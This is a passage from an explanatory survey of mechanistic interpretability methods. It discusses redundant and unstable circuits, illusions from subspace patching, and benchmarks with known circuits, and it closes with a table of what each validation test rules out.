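Yavuz tested whether the problem is peculiar to tiny networks, using riddles that take two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model first has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate one, such as "Simba". In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one on 28 of 32 riddles. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did so.

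Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model was not very confident in its original answer.

Such subsets may be parts of one mechanism rather than rival mechanisms, because the neurons' combined effect was fairly close to the sum of their individual effects. Suppose four neurons each push the answer by 1, and a total push of 2 is enough to change it. The four can then be split into two pairs that each change the answer, but the best explanation is a single mechanism that uses all four. The results do rule out the claim that a group of neurons is indispensable just because changing it changes the answer.

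For circuits made of connections, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes measuring how much two equally faithful circuits differ by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 20 of them shared, would score 20/180, or about 0.11. Yavuz reports that Chen and others have found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was indispensable.

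*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different connections were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. So when a search finds a different circuit for each variant of a prompt, the model may still be doing the same thing each time, and the search may be picking one of many equivalent circuits. In that case, the differences between circuits matter less for claims about what the model computes, but they still undermine claims that particular connections are *the* circuit.

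The opposite mistake, reporting one circuit when the model uses more than one, is also possible. Most search methods average over a set of prompts and return a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods don't check whether the model handles all the prompts the same way, and can't return two circuits if it doesn't.

### Circuits that change from run to run

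Some of the variety comes from the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate described earlier to every connection. For the name and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 Small, a connection's importance varied from prompt to prompt even when they replaced the estimate with exact measurements. Because the search averages over a limited sample of prompts and applies a cut-off, small differences between samples can produce different circuits. With a cut-off of 0.1, a connection that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on another is in the first circuit but not the second.

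A stable core might emerge if connections were weighted by importance. *CIRCUS* (2026) looks for such a core by running the circuit search with many settings and recording how often each connection appears. It divides the connections into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. So far it has covered only short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further by repeating the search on many randomly reduced versions of the data. It includes only parts that appear often enough and leaves borderline cases undecided. On 100 classes of images, circuits from 40 runs had an average overlap of 0.973, and even the least stable classes stayed above 0.95. The experiment used an image classifier, so we don't yet know whether circuits in language models can be made as stable. A stable circuit can also be wrong, because a method can make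 the same mistake every time.

### The dispute over patching in subspaces

Researchers sometimes patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, as Lee and colleagues did when they swapped the categories of two list items. If the answer changes, that doesn't prove that the model stores the relevant information in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that such a patch can switch on a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

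A made-up example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on prompts about Rome and −1 on prompts about Paris, but no later layer uses it. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0 on all these prompts, although later layers add three times its activation to the logit of "Rome". Neither neuron helps the model tell the cities apart.

Suppose we now patch the direction in which both neurons increase equally, using a Paris prompt as the source and a Rome prompt as the target. The activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the logit of "Rome" falls by 3. The patch uses the information in neuron 1 to activate neuron 2, which never happens on a normal prompt. Patching both neurons completely gives (−1, 0) and leaves the logit unchanged, so comparing the two patches exposes the illusion in this case.

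The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because it may well find one like this. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method for locating a proposed variable in a network, uses gradient descent to find its directions.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued, among other things, that explanations found with DAS still predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once researchers state what an explanation is for. Stating the purpose settles the matter for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answer when nobody intervenes, which is what most claims about circuits concern.

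### Benchmarks with and without an answer key

Researchers can check a search method by applying it to a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which steps the model performs. The two built-in programs that passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests came from Tracr. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x.

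Which connections belong in a circuit can depend on the method of ablation. In a model that calculates proportions, for example, one connection carries information about token positions from the input to an attention head. Replacing its value with zeros destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. But the positions are the same in every input, so replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, and the connection can be left out.

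ACDC had seemed to do poorly on these models when it used values from altered inputs as replacements, because Conmy and colleagues' answer key listed the connections needed when the replacements are zeros. When Miller and colleagues corrected the key, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

Unlike trained models, compiled models also have no redundancy or superposition unless someone adds it. InterpBench reduces this difference by training small transformers to follow a known circuit. Success on such models is still only a minimum requirement, because a method that finds designed circuits may fail on circuits that no one designed.

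The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also compares methods on ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour. The resulting ranking can show which method finds more faithful circuits under one set of rules, but it has the same problems as the faithfulness scores it is based on. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

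The table shows what a good result on each test can rule out and what it leaves open.

| Test | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts, compared with random parts | That the parts have no special effect on these prompts | Whether they carry information specific to the prompt |
| Faithfulness | That the circuit alone performs much worse on average, under one kind of ablation | Whether the full model uses the circuit in the same way |
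| Causal scrubbing | That what the hypothesis leaves out greatly improves average performance | Features that always occur together, and omitted parts that lower performance |
| Comparison with random circuits | That the circuit's faithfulness is due to chance | Whether other circuits do equally well |
| Minimality | That many connections are individually unnecessary | Whether connections outside the circuit also matter |
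| Patching a subspace | That changing this direction can't affect the answer | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Repeating the search | That the circuit depends on one sample or setting | Errors that the method makes every time |
| Models with known circuits | That the method fails even in simple cases | Whether it works on ordinary trained models |
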